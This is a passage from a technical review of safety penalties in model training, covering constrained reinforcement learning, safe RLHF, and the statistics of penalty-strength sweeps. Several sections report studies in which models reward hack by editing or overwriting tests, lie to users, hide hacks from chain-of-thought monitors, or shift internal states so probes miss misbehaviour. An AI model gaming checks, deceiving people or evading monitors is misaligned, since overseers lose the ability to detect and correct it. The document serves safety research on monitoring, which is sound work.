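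In another experiment by Bohez and colleagues, a simulated humanoid learned to walk with a reward that included a bonus for gentle control, but it used slightly more control effort than one trained without the bonus (29.6 against 26.8). They suggest that the way the bonus entered the reward may have changed which behaviour was best. The bonus and the measured effort were also calculated with different formulas, so training could improve one without improving the other.

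In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested eight values of the penalty weight λ, from 0.00001 to 100, on five simulated robots with a limit on the force their motors applied. Values of 1 and above usually led to smaller violations and lower rewards than values of 0.1 and below, but no λ worked well on every task.

At the high values of λ, violations often fell quickly and then rose again as training continued, especially for three of the robots. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the source of the training data. The sweep used an earlier method, evolutionary reinforcement learning, in which a population of agents, selected only for reward, gathers experience for the main agent. As these agents' unsafe experience filled the main agent's memory, the penalty became less effective. A strength curve measured after 100,000 steps could therefore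 look different from one measured after 500,000 for the same values of λ.

Finding a good fixed penalty gets harder as the number of rules grows. Roy and colleagues tried seven weights for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With one rule, to keep looking at a marker, the agent obeyed at all seven weights. When they added a second rule, to stay out of lava, only two of the 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that obeyed both rules and did its task well. With a third rule about energy, none of the 343 combinations succeeded. Raising the weight on one rule reduces the relative importance of the other rules, so it can make an agent safer by one measure and less safe by another.

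### A fixed penalty that made a language model safer

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives a theoretical reason to expect a higher λ to help. Its method, CS-RLHF, charges a language model only when its average cost exceeds the limit:

J_R(π) − λ max(0, J_C(π) − d)

The policy that maximises reward minus λ times the excess cost scores at least as high on that objective as the best policy that obeys the limit. Its penalty therefore can't be larger than the extra reward it gains by breaking the limit, so the excess cost is at most the range of possible rewards divided by λ. If rewards span 6 points, the excess is at most 0.6 at λ = 10 and 0.2 at λ = 30.

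The model with λ fixed at 30 scored as safer but less helpful than the one whose λ moved between 3 and 10. But the safety scores came from the cost model, the classifier that also supplied the penalty during training, so they can't show whether the language model had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

A separate experiment in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compared the fixed penalty with the adaptive multiplier of Safe RLHF, an earlier method, using both methods' cost models to train each. The table gives the share of answers that human judges considered safe.

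| Cost model used in training | Adaptive multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| CS-RLHF | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The fixed penalty improved results by about 18 points with the newer cost model but only 6 with the older one. On a test set of 1,000 labelled answers, the older model flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The newer model, retrained for this comparison on the same data as the older one, flagged 526 of the unsafe answers and only 22 of the safe ones. A penalty based on the older model penalizes nearly every answer, so it does little to train the language model to favor safe answers over unsafe ones.

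## When does penalising visible misbehaviour increase hidden misbehaviour?

Hidden misbehaviour can increase when undetected misbehaviour scores well and the model has the chance to discover this during training. Total misbehaviour often falls at the same time. In experiments that varied the penalty's strength, light penalties mostly failed to stop open misbehaviour. Heavy penalties usually reduced the total, but some left the monitor less able to recognise the misbehaviour that remained.

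### Reasoning, reward hacking and monitors

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this text as a boon for safety researchers, although it may leave out some of the model's reasoning.

Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing a set of tests may delete a test that exposes a bug instead of fixing the bug. Models often discuss such shortcuts in their reasoning before taking them, so reading the reasoning can help detect reward hacking.

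A monitor is a separate system that scores a model's work for signs of misbehaviour. It may be another language model that reads the reasoning or the answer, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input. Developers can simply observe the monitor's score, or they can penalise it by subtracting λ times the score from the reward. The safety metric is how often the model actually misbehaves, which has to be measured some other way.

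Using a monitor this way may make it less useful later. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the ability to identify what a model is doing, such as whether it will cause harm, as a core part of OpenAI's safety arguments. Pachocki expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning anyway, because better pretraining helps them solve problems without writing anything down and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write.

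### What has to increase?

Suppose a model cheats on 100 out of 1,000 tasks and hides 10 of those cases from its monitor. The table gives three possible results of adding a penalty.

| | Total cheating | Hidden cheating | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Result A | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Result B | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Result C | 120 | 100 | 83% |

The hidden share of cheating rises every time, even in result A, where the model does less of both visible and hidden cheating. A rising share alone therefore doesn't show that a penalty backfired. In result C, the model cheats more overall, which is a full reversal on any reasonable metric.

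Whether the penalty helped in Result B depends on what happens to the cheating that the monitor catches. If nobody acts on the monitor's warnings once the model is in use, all 60 cases do harm, and the penalty has helped. If the developer blocks everything the monitor flags, only the hidden cases do harm, and those have quadrupled.

### Penalising the reasoning itself

In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to penalise reasoning that revealed a plan to reward hack. They used the true labels of what the model had done only for evaluation. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions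 for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that these penalties can fail to suppress the hacking itself. This is a shift from open to hidden hacking, so hidden hacking can increase even if the total doesn't.

Google later reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning in one of its own runs (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, and the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

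Both of those shares are of all reward hacks, so the change in the number of silent hacks depends on the change in the total. The 61% may not be a fall in openly discussed hacks, but if it is, we can estimate both changes. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 89 were open and 11 silent. A 61% fall would leave about 35 open hacks. These would be 63.6% of the final total, so the total would be about 54, including 20 silent hacks. Total hacking would have nearly halved while silent hacking nearly doubled.

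But the 61% refers to hacking-related words, not hacks, and the same passage contradicts this calculation by reporting that features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If these features track the number of hacks, 100 hacks became 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 open. Silent hacks then roughly quadrupled, and open ones fell by only a tenth. The model could still have used far fewer hacking-related words if it discussed each open hack more briefly.

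The features may not track hacks exactly, but the number of silent hacks almost certainly grew. Total hacking would have had to fall by 69% for that number to stay level, and the only evidence about the total suggests it rose.

It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in total hacking. Google's figures compare the start of training with the end, and models often hack more as training goes on, with or without a penalty, so the extra hacks might have appeared anyway. The penalty probably did make the model mention its hacks less, because in a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout.

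Excluding the reasoning from the penalty may not always prevent hidden misbehaviour. Wong and colleagues cite *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) as a sign that monitors that read only the output can also lead models to obscure their reasoning. The effect may also vary in size between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models have tended to be better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and a model with less control might not have stopped disclosing its misbehaviour there so readily.

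### How accurate must a lie detector be?

Cundy and Gleave studied a penalty on lying, and they could check every answer against the truth. They built 65,000 examples in which a user asks an assistant about background information it has. In one example, a company's log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

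The lie detector was a probe on the internal states of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The experiment simulated reviewers who prefer a pleasant lie unless the detector alerts them to it. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1. These scores stayed fixed, so the experiment varied how often lying was penalised, not the size of the penalty.

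One training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and is trained to favour those that score above the group's average. The other was DPO, which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers. The table gives results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Answers that were lies after training |
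|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers before this training, so GRPO with the weaker detector made it far more dishonest. Some of the increase came from the simulated reviewers, which also rewarded lying. But the penalty should have been enough to deter ordinary lies. If the detector catches 57% of lies, an average lie earns 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 points, while telling the truth earns 1 point. The model lied anyway because the detector missed nearly all its lies, and each missed lie earned 2 points.

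A larger penalty for caught lies wouldn't have changed those 2 points, just as a larger λ didn't change the covert policy's reward in the three-policy example. Catching more lies did reduce deception. With GRPO, the deception rate was above 85% when the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, and dropped steeply once it caught more. With DPO, the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO tries out many answers and gets feedback on each, while DPO trains on only one fixed pair per prompt and has little opportunity to learn which lies go undetected.

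The models became honest at high detection rates, but perfect training would not have had this result, because an undetected lie is worth twice as much as the truth even when the detector catches 95% of lies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model guiding GRPO had too few examples of undetected lies to learn what they had in common. When they gave it more precise information about the scores, the detector had to catch a larger share of lies before training produced an honest model. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which could raise the required detection rate further, but their comparison of models with one, three and eight billion parameters was too noisy to show a trend.

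### Keeping the model close to an honest one

GRPO also includes the usual penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting model. Although this penalty doesn't target lying, it decided the outcome when the detector caught only about 68% of lies. The deception rate then fell towards zero as β rose. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the lowest values the model's writing became repetitive and formulaic. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, β mattered much less, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

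A strong tie to the starting model helps because that model was mostly honest and, when it lied, did so in ordinary ways that the detector recognises. It would not help if the starting model already lied in ways that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models can use such a strong tie, since training for reasoning tends to use lower and lower values of β.

In a cheaper version of the method that skips review, making the detector more sensitive eventually seemed to increase lying. Normally, a careful reviewer checks each flagged answer, so a truthful answer keeps its point even after a false alarm. Without the review, every flagged answer gets −1. Under this rule, GRPO produced mostly honest models when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies, but lying increased again between 90% and 100%.

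False alarms are a plausible cause of the increase. To catch more than 99% of lies, the detector had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers. Each truthful answer that loses points teaches the model what the detector flags, which is different from what is dishonest. The result is preliminary, and the evidence for the increase comes largely from one model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies. There was no such turning point with human review.

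### When a heavier penalty reduced cheating

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the penalty directly. It used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve programming problems in up to three attempts. The model could edit both its solution and the tests, and it was told to make the tests pass by any means necessary, so a high rate of cheating without a penalty is to be expected. The reward was 1 for passing the tests, minus a penalty of λ times a monitor's score between 0 and 1.

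The experiment compared two kinds of monitor. HackTrace reads internal states while the model writes code. The self-report probe reads the internal state afterwards, once the model has been asked whether it responded truthfully and the answer "Yes" has been filled in for it. Another language model judged which passing solutions were cheats, so the results include cheating that the training monitor missed. The table shows averages on unseen problems for one training setup, over 16 runs for each monitor and penalty strength.

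| λ | Cheating share of passes, HackTrace | Cheating share of passes, self-report probe | Honest passes per attempt, HackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% |

The penalty reduced total misbehaviour rather than just hiding it. Combining the two HackTrace columns shows that cheating passes fell from roughly 36% of all attempts with no penalty to under 1% at λ = 10. Honest passes became more common as cheating declined, so the model didn't simply stop solving problems.

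The reward explains why the lightest penalty had so little effect. A cheat that passes the tests and gets the highest possible monitor score earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure earns 0. At λ = 0.5, the cheat still earns more than the honest failure, so the model can gain from cheating without hiding it. At λ = 2, the cheat earns −1, less than the honest failure.

Beyond λ = 2, the improvement was uneven. In another training setup, the cheating share with HackTrace rose from 2.4% at λ = 2 to 4.7% at λ = 10. This rise is probably noise, because the share fell from 3.0% to 1.5% with an improved version of the monitor. With the self-report probe, it fell from 15.5% to 3.8%.

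When training continued at λ = 1, the cheating rate depended on the monitor. After 260 to 360 steps, models trained with HackTrace had stopped cheating, while those trained with the self-report probe cheated in 50.9% of their passing solutions. At λ = 10, the cheating rate stayed near zero with both monitors.

A heavy penalty did fail with a simpler monitor based only on which words appeared in the code. At λ = 10, the monitor's ability to rank cheats above honest solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, where 0.5 is chance, so it usually rated cheats as less suspicious than honest solutions. By then cheating had returned and made up 46% of passing solutions in training, and the monitor gave 339 of 344 cheats a suspicion score below 0.5.

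This resembles result B. Cheating was still well below the 82% to 91% that Jiang and colleagues measured without a penalty, although their figure came from unseen problems. But the monitor now missed almost all of it, so a developer who relied on the monitor's score would have thought the problem was solved. HackTrace, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

### What a heavy penalty does to the monitor

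Wong and colleagues measured changes in both the misbehaviour and the monitor. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors read only its answers or internal states. Most runs still ended in reward hacking under ordinary penalties based on a probe or a language-model judge.

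They also built artificial monitors by taking the true labels and making a fixed share of them wrong at random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Training can exploit a real monitor's errors because they follow a pattern, which random errors lack. Accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well a monitor will work during training. Four judge models performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it and to allow less hacking.

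If the monitor's errors are random, we can calculate how large the penalty needs to be. Code that runs earns 0.5 points, and passing the tests earns another 3. For a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a penalty equal to the 3 points for passing, Wong and colleagues give an expected reward of about 0.8 points for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, given that honest attempts pass the tests about 35% of the time and sometimes trigger false alarms. The table shows the same calculation for the other two penalty sizes they tested.

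| Penalty, relative to the reward for passing | Expected reward for hacking | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 2 | −1.90 | 0.95 |

With the penalty at half size, hacking yields more reward even though the monitor catches most of it. The experiments with real monitors showed the same pattern. Light penalties didn't reduce hacking, and the model learned to hack in spite of them, without first learning to evade the monitor. Heavier penalties and more sensitive monitors led to fewer runs with hacking. Across configurations, the penalty's share of the reward early in training correlated with the rate of hacking at −0.65.

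The calculation also suggests that making honest attempts more rewarding would discourage hacking without a heavier penalty. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, hacking occurred in 60% of runs without a monitor, compared with 100% on the hard problems.

When the monitor was a probe, heavier penalties also tended to shift the model's internal states further in a direction that made the same text look more innocent to the probe. Wong and colleagues measured this shift by running identical text through the trained model and the original one and checking how much lower the probe's score was in the trained model. The correlation between the shift and the penalty's share of the reward was weak, at 0.24. The shift resembles the compensation between layers in fine-tuning defences.

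In all the runs with an ordinary probe penalty, the model first hacked by exploiting mistakes that the probe already made, and its internal states shifted only after hacking had become common. Checking only the finished model would hide this order. Wong and colleagues note that *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) had not found that ordinary reward penalties were enough to cause such a shift.

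With the heaviest penalty, which was twice the reward for passing and grew in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only incorrect answers. Wong and colleagues count these runs as failures, along with the hacking ones, because the model had learned to avoid the probe's penalty instead of solving problems.

A model can also learn to lower a probe's score without misbehaving. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of hacking from three earlier runs, then used it in ten new runs, where it suppressed hacking every time. The probe's readings stayed reliable in the three runs that repeated the earlier ones. In the other seven, its score for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Misbehaviour had not increased, but the probe had become less reliable for telling whether it would.

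Discarding flagged answers avoided this problem. The model learns nothing from a discarded answer, whereas a penalty pushes it towards answers with lower scores. When probes did the flagging, discarding left the internal states unchanged, although some models still hacked by exploiting the probe's existing mistakes. Discarding brought no benefit when judges did the flagging.

Stronger enforcement worked well elsewhere when the monitor was good enough. In a task where the model wrote short biographies, it learned to invent facts because the reward favoured detail. A penalty from an ordinary judge didn't help. A more capable judge with a lower threshold for flagging answers, combined with easier problems, cut the hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points compared with no monitor. The better judge and the lower threshold were both essential. The best version with a probe cut the rate by only 9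 points. The probe caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model changed.

A monitor kept out of training can reveal hidden misbehaviour, as HackTrace did when the word-based monitor failed, but it may also miss it. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

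## How can one tell a real reversal from noise, and find its cause?

A reversal is probably real if it is much larger than the chance variation between samples of test prompts and between training runs. Many published sweeps include only one run at each penalty strength, so they can't show how much results vary between runs. Once repeated runs confirm a reversal, the first step in finding its cause is to check whether the penalised quantity P falls as the penalty grows, as it should.

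### Error from the test prompts

For a harmful score of p, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error from testing only n prompts, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

In the Booster sweep, Huang and colleagues scored each model on 1,000 prompts. The standard error is 0.70 percentage points for the 5.2% at λ = 20 and 1.34 points for the 23.4% at λ = 50. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.51 points. The 18.2-point gap is about 12 standard errors. Chance in the choice of prompts produces a gap of more than two standard errors only about 5% of the time, so it can't explain this one.

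*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* reports a very different sweep, testing a hybrid defence that combines Booster's penalty with Vaccine, an older method that trains a model to keep refusing when its internal states are disturbed. The researchers gave a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this safety training, fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples and tested it on ten harmful prompts. The table shows the results as they varied λ, the weight on Booster's penalty. The moderation score is an OpenAI tool's rating of how unsafe a text is, so lower is safer.

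| λ | Refusals out of 10 | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3 | 0.362 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.329 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.338 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.283 |

The refusal rate rises from 30% to 40% and falls back to 30%, but each change is a single answer out of ten. The 10-point gap is about half its standard error of 21 points. The paper also reports a second run at λ = 0.001 with the same settings, and that model refused only two prompts. Retraining therefore changed the refusal rate by more than the entire sweep did. The paper says the four runs don't establish that λ controls how much refusal survives. They don't rule out an effect either, since a test this small could easily miss a difference of 20 points. The paper estimates that distinguishing a 50% refusal rate from a 40% one would take several hundred prompts per setting.

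The standard-error formula becomes unreliable in small tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 20 prompts, the formula gives an error of zero, which would mean the model is certain never to give one. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 0% to 16%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends using it or a Bayesian interval. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

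Because models sample their answers, the same model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging each prompt by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. The formula already accounts for this randomness when applied to an overall score with one answer per prompt, but identifying which prompts a stronger penalty made worse requires several answers to each.

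### Variation between training runs

The standard error leaves out chance variation in training because it is calculated for a single trained model. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, typically sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters, so changing the seed alone produces a different model.

Booster reports harmful scores of 8.3% in one table and 4.0% in another for what appears to be the same default setting. The scores are four standard errors apart, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to account for the difference.

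Other studies have measured the variation directly. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models five times each on harmless instructions, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which measured accuracy rather than safety, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error on a 1,000-item test.

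The variation can be much larger in image classifiers. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one could prove that no small change to an image would alter the classifier's answer. The best and worst of ten seeds were 83 points apart.

Booster's reversal is much more convincing at λ = 100 than at λ = 50. With one run per setting, the gap between λ = 20 and λ = 50 would be only two standard errors if individual runs had a standard deviation of about 6 points. That much variation is plausible, so the result at λ = 50 needs repeating. For the 72-point rise from λ = 20 to λ = 100 to be only two standard errors, the standard deviation would have to be about 25 points. The sweep of the simulated step also supports this rise somewhat, since all three of the longest steps gave scores above 70%.

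Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Suppose runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points and the prompts add an error of 1 point to each score. With one run per setting, the standard error of the gap between two settings is 7.2 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 7.1, while four runs per setting would reduce it to 3.8.

A developer can test for a reversal by repeating only the apparent turning point and one much stronger setting. Repeating the run with no penalty as well shows whether the reversal is partial or full. With three runs at each setting, the gap between two settings should be about 2.8 standard errors, not 2, to count as significant at the usual 5% level, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

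Such repetition is uncommon because training is expensive, and papers that do it may not repeat every method. *HARC* (2026), for example, retrained its own method with three seeds but used one seed for each of the other trained methods. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that changing only the seed of the fine-tuning attack could make two published defences fail.

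Repeated training runs from one base model also don't show how much results vary between base models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to base models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two safety-training seeds per run. The safety-training seed explained 19% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked, the pretraining run 32% and the dataset 49%. A reversal that appears with every seed on one base model may therefore be weaker or absent on another.

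### Does the curve really turn?

A common test for a turn is to fit a quadratic, y = a + bx + cx², and check whether c differs significantly from zero. But a quadratic can't level off, so if a curve falls steeply and then stays flat, the best-fitting quadratic often rises at the far end.

A quadratic fit can suggest a reversal that isn't in the data, as the Safety Anchor results show. The harmful score dropped steeply between λ = 0 and λ = 50, then changed little up to λ = 200. The best-fitting quadratic reaches its lowest point at λ = 138, where it predicts an impossible harmful score of −9%. It then rises about 15 points by λ = 200, although the measured score fell slightly between λ = 100 and λ = 200. The fitted curve turns upward because of the steep drop at low λ.

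In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) found the same problem in a published study of how workers' use of AI relates to their creativity. The study's quadratic fit suggested that creativity eventually declines as AI use increases. Removing the lightest users made the apparent decline among the heaviest users disappear.

*Two Lines* (Simonsohn, 2018) proposes fitting one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The curve counts as U-shaped only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is statistically significant. Neither part of the curve has to be straight, because each line only estimates the average slope over its part of the range. The lines don't have to meet, and a procedure chooses the dividing point to strengthen whichever line has the weaker evidence. An earlier post, *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017), explains that the calculation must allow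 for noise that varies along the curve, or it will find too many false turns. This matters when x is penalty strength, because a strong penalty can make training more erratic.

Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, keep the quadratic or a similar formula but test its slope at both ends of the range. For a U shape, the slope must be significantly negative at the lowest x and significantly positive at the highest. This is equivalent to checking that a confidence interval for the turning point lies entirely inside the range. The 2007 version of the paper applies the test to data on national income and inequality, where inequality is expected to rise and then fall as income grows. The squared term was 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the downward slope at the highest incomes was only 1.85 standard errors from zero, so the evidence for a turn was weaker than the usual test of the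 squared term implied.

The Lind–Mehlum test detects turning points too close to the edge of the data, but its result still depends on the chosen formula. Simonsohn objects that the quadratic version is valid only if the true relationship is quadratic. A curve that drops sharply and then levels off, like Safety Anchor's, violates that assumption.

Neither test works well on a typical sweep, which has too few points. A straight line through Booster's results at λ = 20, 50 and 100 rises by almost a point of harmful score for each unit of λ, yet its p-value is about 0.09. Even with a rise this large, three points can't establish a slope without outside information about the noise. With so few settings, repeated runs at and beyond the turning point are more informative than a fitted curve.

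### The bias from choosing the best result

The lowest score in a sweep tends to be lower than that setting's true score. Suppose eight penalty strengths all have a true harmful score of 10%, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the eight will average about 5.7%. If a developer picks that setting and reports its score from the same test, the penalty will look much better than it is.

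The same luck creates false turning points. In this example the true curve is flat, but three times out of four the lowest score falls at one of the six inner settings, so the score appears to improve and then get worse. Measuring a reversal from the lowest point also exaggerates its size, though in Booster that bias is small compared with the 72-point rise.

The remedy is to choose a setting with one set of data and score it with another. Chang and colleagues did this with the prompts that most often broke a model. They selected the prompts using half of the model's answers and measured its failure rate on the other half, so luck in the selection couldn't carry over to the measurement.

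Testing the chosen model from a penalty sweep on new prompts may not be enough, because the model could also come from a lucky training run. How much the training run matters varies. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites earlier work in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on a second, so their advantage was mostly luck in the test. In its own experiments, the seeds' results on two test sets had a correlation of 0.96 for one dataset and 0.46 for another, so some seeds did produce more robust models. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds and testing it on new prompts removes the luck from both the training run and the test.

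### Finding the cause

To diagnose a reversal, a developer needs to measure P on the training data, the task loss, general ability and the safety metric for the models on either side of the turning point. The table shows which causes to suspect and how to check them.

| What happened as the penalty grew | Suspect | Check | Result that counts against the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| P rose | Optimisation instability | Retrain with smaller steps | P now falls, but safety is just as bad |
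| P fell, and general ability or internal safety features collapsed | Representational damage | Train probes to detect dangerous requests | Probes work as well as they do without the penalty |
| P fell and ability held | Evasion or a poor proxy | Use a different measure or a stronger attack | The new measure improves along with P |

If P rose when only λ changed, a developer can often find out without retraining which run missed its minimum, by computing the stronger penalty's objective, f + λP, for both models. If the model trained with the weaker penalty has the lower value, the stronger run missed its minimum. The opposite result is inconclusive, because both runs could have missed. Unlike comparing P alone, this test also works when the strength setting is the size of a simulated attack, as long as both models are evaluated on the same objective. Applying it to Booster's models at λ =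 20 and λ = 100 would help to settle whether the optimiser failed.

Retraining with a smaller learning rate then tests the diagnosis, since a rate that works with a weak penalty can be too high for a strong one. A run with a tenth of the learning rate needs roughly ten times as many steps, or the results may differ only because the model trained less. If P falls and safety recovers, instability was probably the cause. If P falls but safety doesn't recover, the objective needs to be examined.

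If P fell but the model lost general ability, the penalty may have destroyed features that safe behaviour depends on. The developer can test this by training a probe to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Each model needs a new probe, because an old one can fail when the features have merely moved. The dangerous and harmless test requests should have similar wording, such as "how do I kill a person" and "how do I kill a computer process", so that the probe can't succeed by detecting alarming words. If the new probe works, the model has kept the information but may no longer act on it, as Zhu and colleagues found after fine-tuning on reasoning problems.

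If P fell and ability held steady, the next step is to measure what the penalty doesn't cover. A classifier trained against a one-step attack can be tested with a multi-step attack. If the penalty applies to only some of a network's layers, the others can be checked for compensation. If the system is evading the penalty, the wider measure should get worse as P improves. Another option is to remove a suspected incentive, for example by penalizing a crashed robot arm for its unused steps.

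If the wider measure improves too, the model may have learned to behave well only on its training data. Computing P on held-out data would show whether it has. The safety metric could also be flawed. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* includes a harm score that counts alarming keywords. A polite refusal containing "harmful", "illegal" and "address" scores 30, while a dangerous answer that uses none of the listed words scores 0. After harmful fine-tuning, the hybrid defence's refusal rate dropped from 100% to 20%, yet its harm score improved from 24 to 20. Reading a sample of the answers would reveal this kind of flaw.

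### Where the signs overlap

Instability can also destroy a model's features, so a diverging run may have both a high P and a collapse in ability. If smaller steps lower P and restore ability, the instability caused the damage. If P falls but ability stays low, the penalty itself is probably causing it.

A penalty can also damage only the features behind safe behaviour. General ability then stays intact, so the damage looks like evasion until someone trains a probe to look for those features. Even if the probe fails, the features may still be present in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. To help distinguish hidden features from missing ones, one could train a more flexible probe, or briefly retrain the model to refuse and see how quickly refusal returns.

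Evasion can look like instability because it may appear suddenly. In catastrophic overfitting, robustness can vanish within one pass through the data while the model still appears robust to the attack used in training. A sudden change in the safety metric is therefore weak evidence of instability unless the objective also got worse.

The task loss can reveal a cause that the other measurements miss. If this loss rose in Booster at λ = 100 while P fell, the penalty may have outweighed the refusal training. In that case, general ability might not change, and probes might still detect dangerous requests.

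A reversal may also have more than one cause, so a successful check may explain only part of it. If the harmful score was 5% at the best setting and 77% at a stronger penalty, and smaller steps brought the 77% down to 30%, instability would account for 47 of the 72 points, and the other 25 would still need an explanation.

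## How should penalty strength be chosen?

Developers should test a wide range of strengths, including zero, and choose one from the middle of a region where the safety metric is good. Quicker search rules are based on the assumption that a stronger penalty always improves safety, so they adjust the penalty in the wrong direction once it is past the point where strengthening it makes the metric worse.

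### Why common search rules fail

Suppose a developer using Booster wants a harmful score of at most 10%. The simplest rule is to train a model, measure its score, and double λ if the score is too high. This works when the developer starts at λ = 1, where the score was 26.0%. They should be able to stop by λ = 8, which lies between two tested settings that scored 8.3% and 6.0%. The rule fails when they start at λ = 50, where the score was 23.4%, because doubling λ to 100 raises the score to 77.2%. The developer would then try λ = 200, but Huang and colleagues tested nothing above 100.

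Bisection starts with one strength that is too weak and one that is strong enough, tests the midpoint, and keeps whichever half of the range must contain the answer. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate it with a penalty that pushes a network's parameters to zero. It took five steps to find a strength that set half of them to zero. Bisection suits that problem because a stronger penalty reliably produces more zeros.

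With Booster, a developer might search between 0 and 100, assuming that 100 is strong enough. The midpoint, 50, scores 23.4%, so bisection discards everything below it, including every tested setting that meets the target. If all the scores between 50 and 100 are above 10%, the search converges on 100, the worst setting in the sweep. Bisecting by ratio between 1 and 100 would test 10 first and find a score of 6.0%, but only because 10 happens to be among the settings that meet the target. Testing λ = 100 at the start would reveal the problem, because bisection can't work when both ends of the range miss the target.

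An adaptive multiplier makes the same assumption. If it followed the harmful score, the update would be

λ ← max(0, λ + η (harmful score − 10%))

If we join Booster's measured scores with straight lines, the score falls below 10% at about λ = 4.6 and rises above it again at about λ = 28. A score above 10% raises λ and a score below 10% lowers it, so the feedback corrects errors near 4.6 but magnifies them near 28. With small updates, a λ that starts at 27 drifts down to 4.6, while one that starts at 30 keeps rising.

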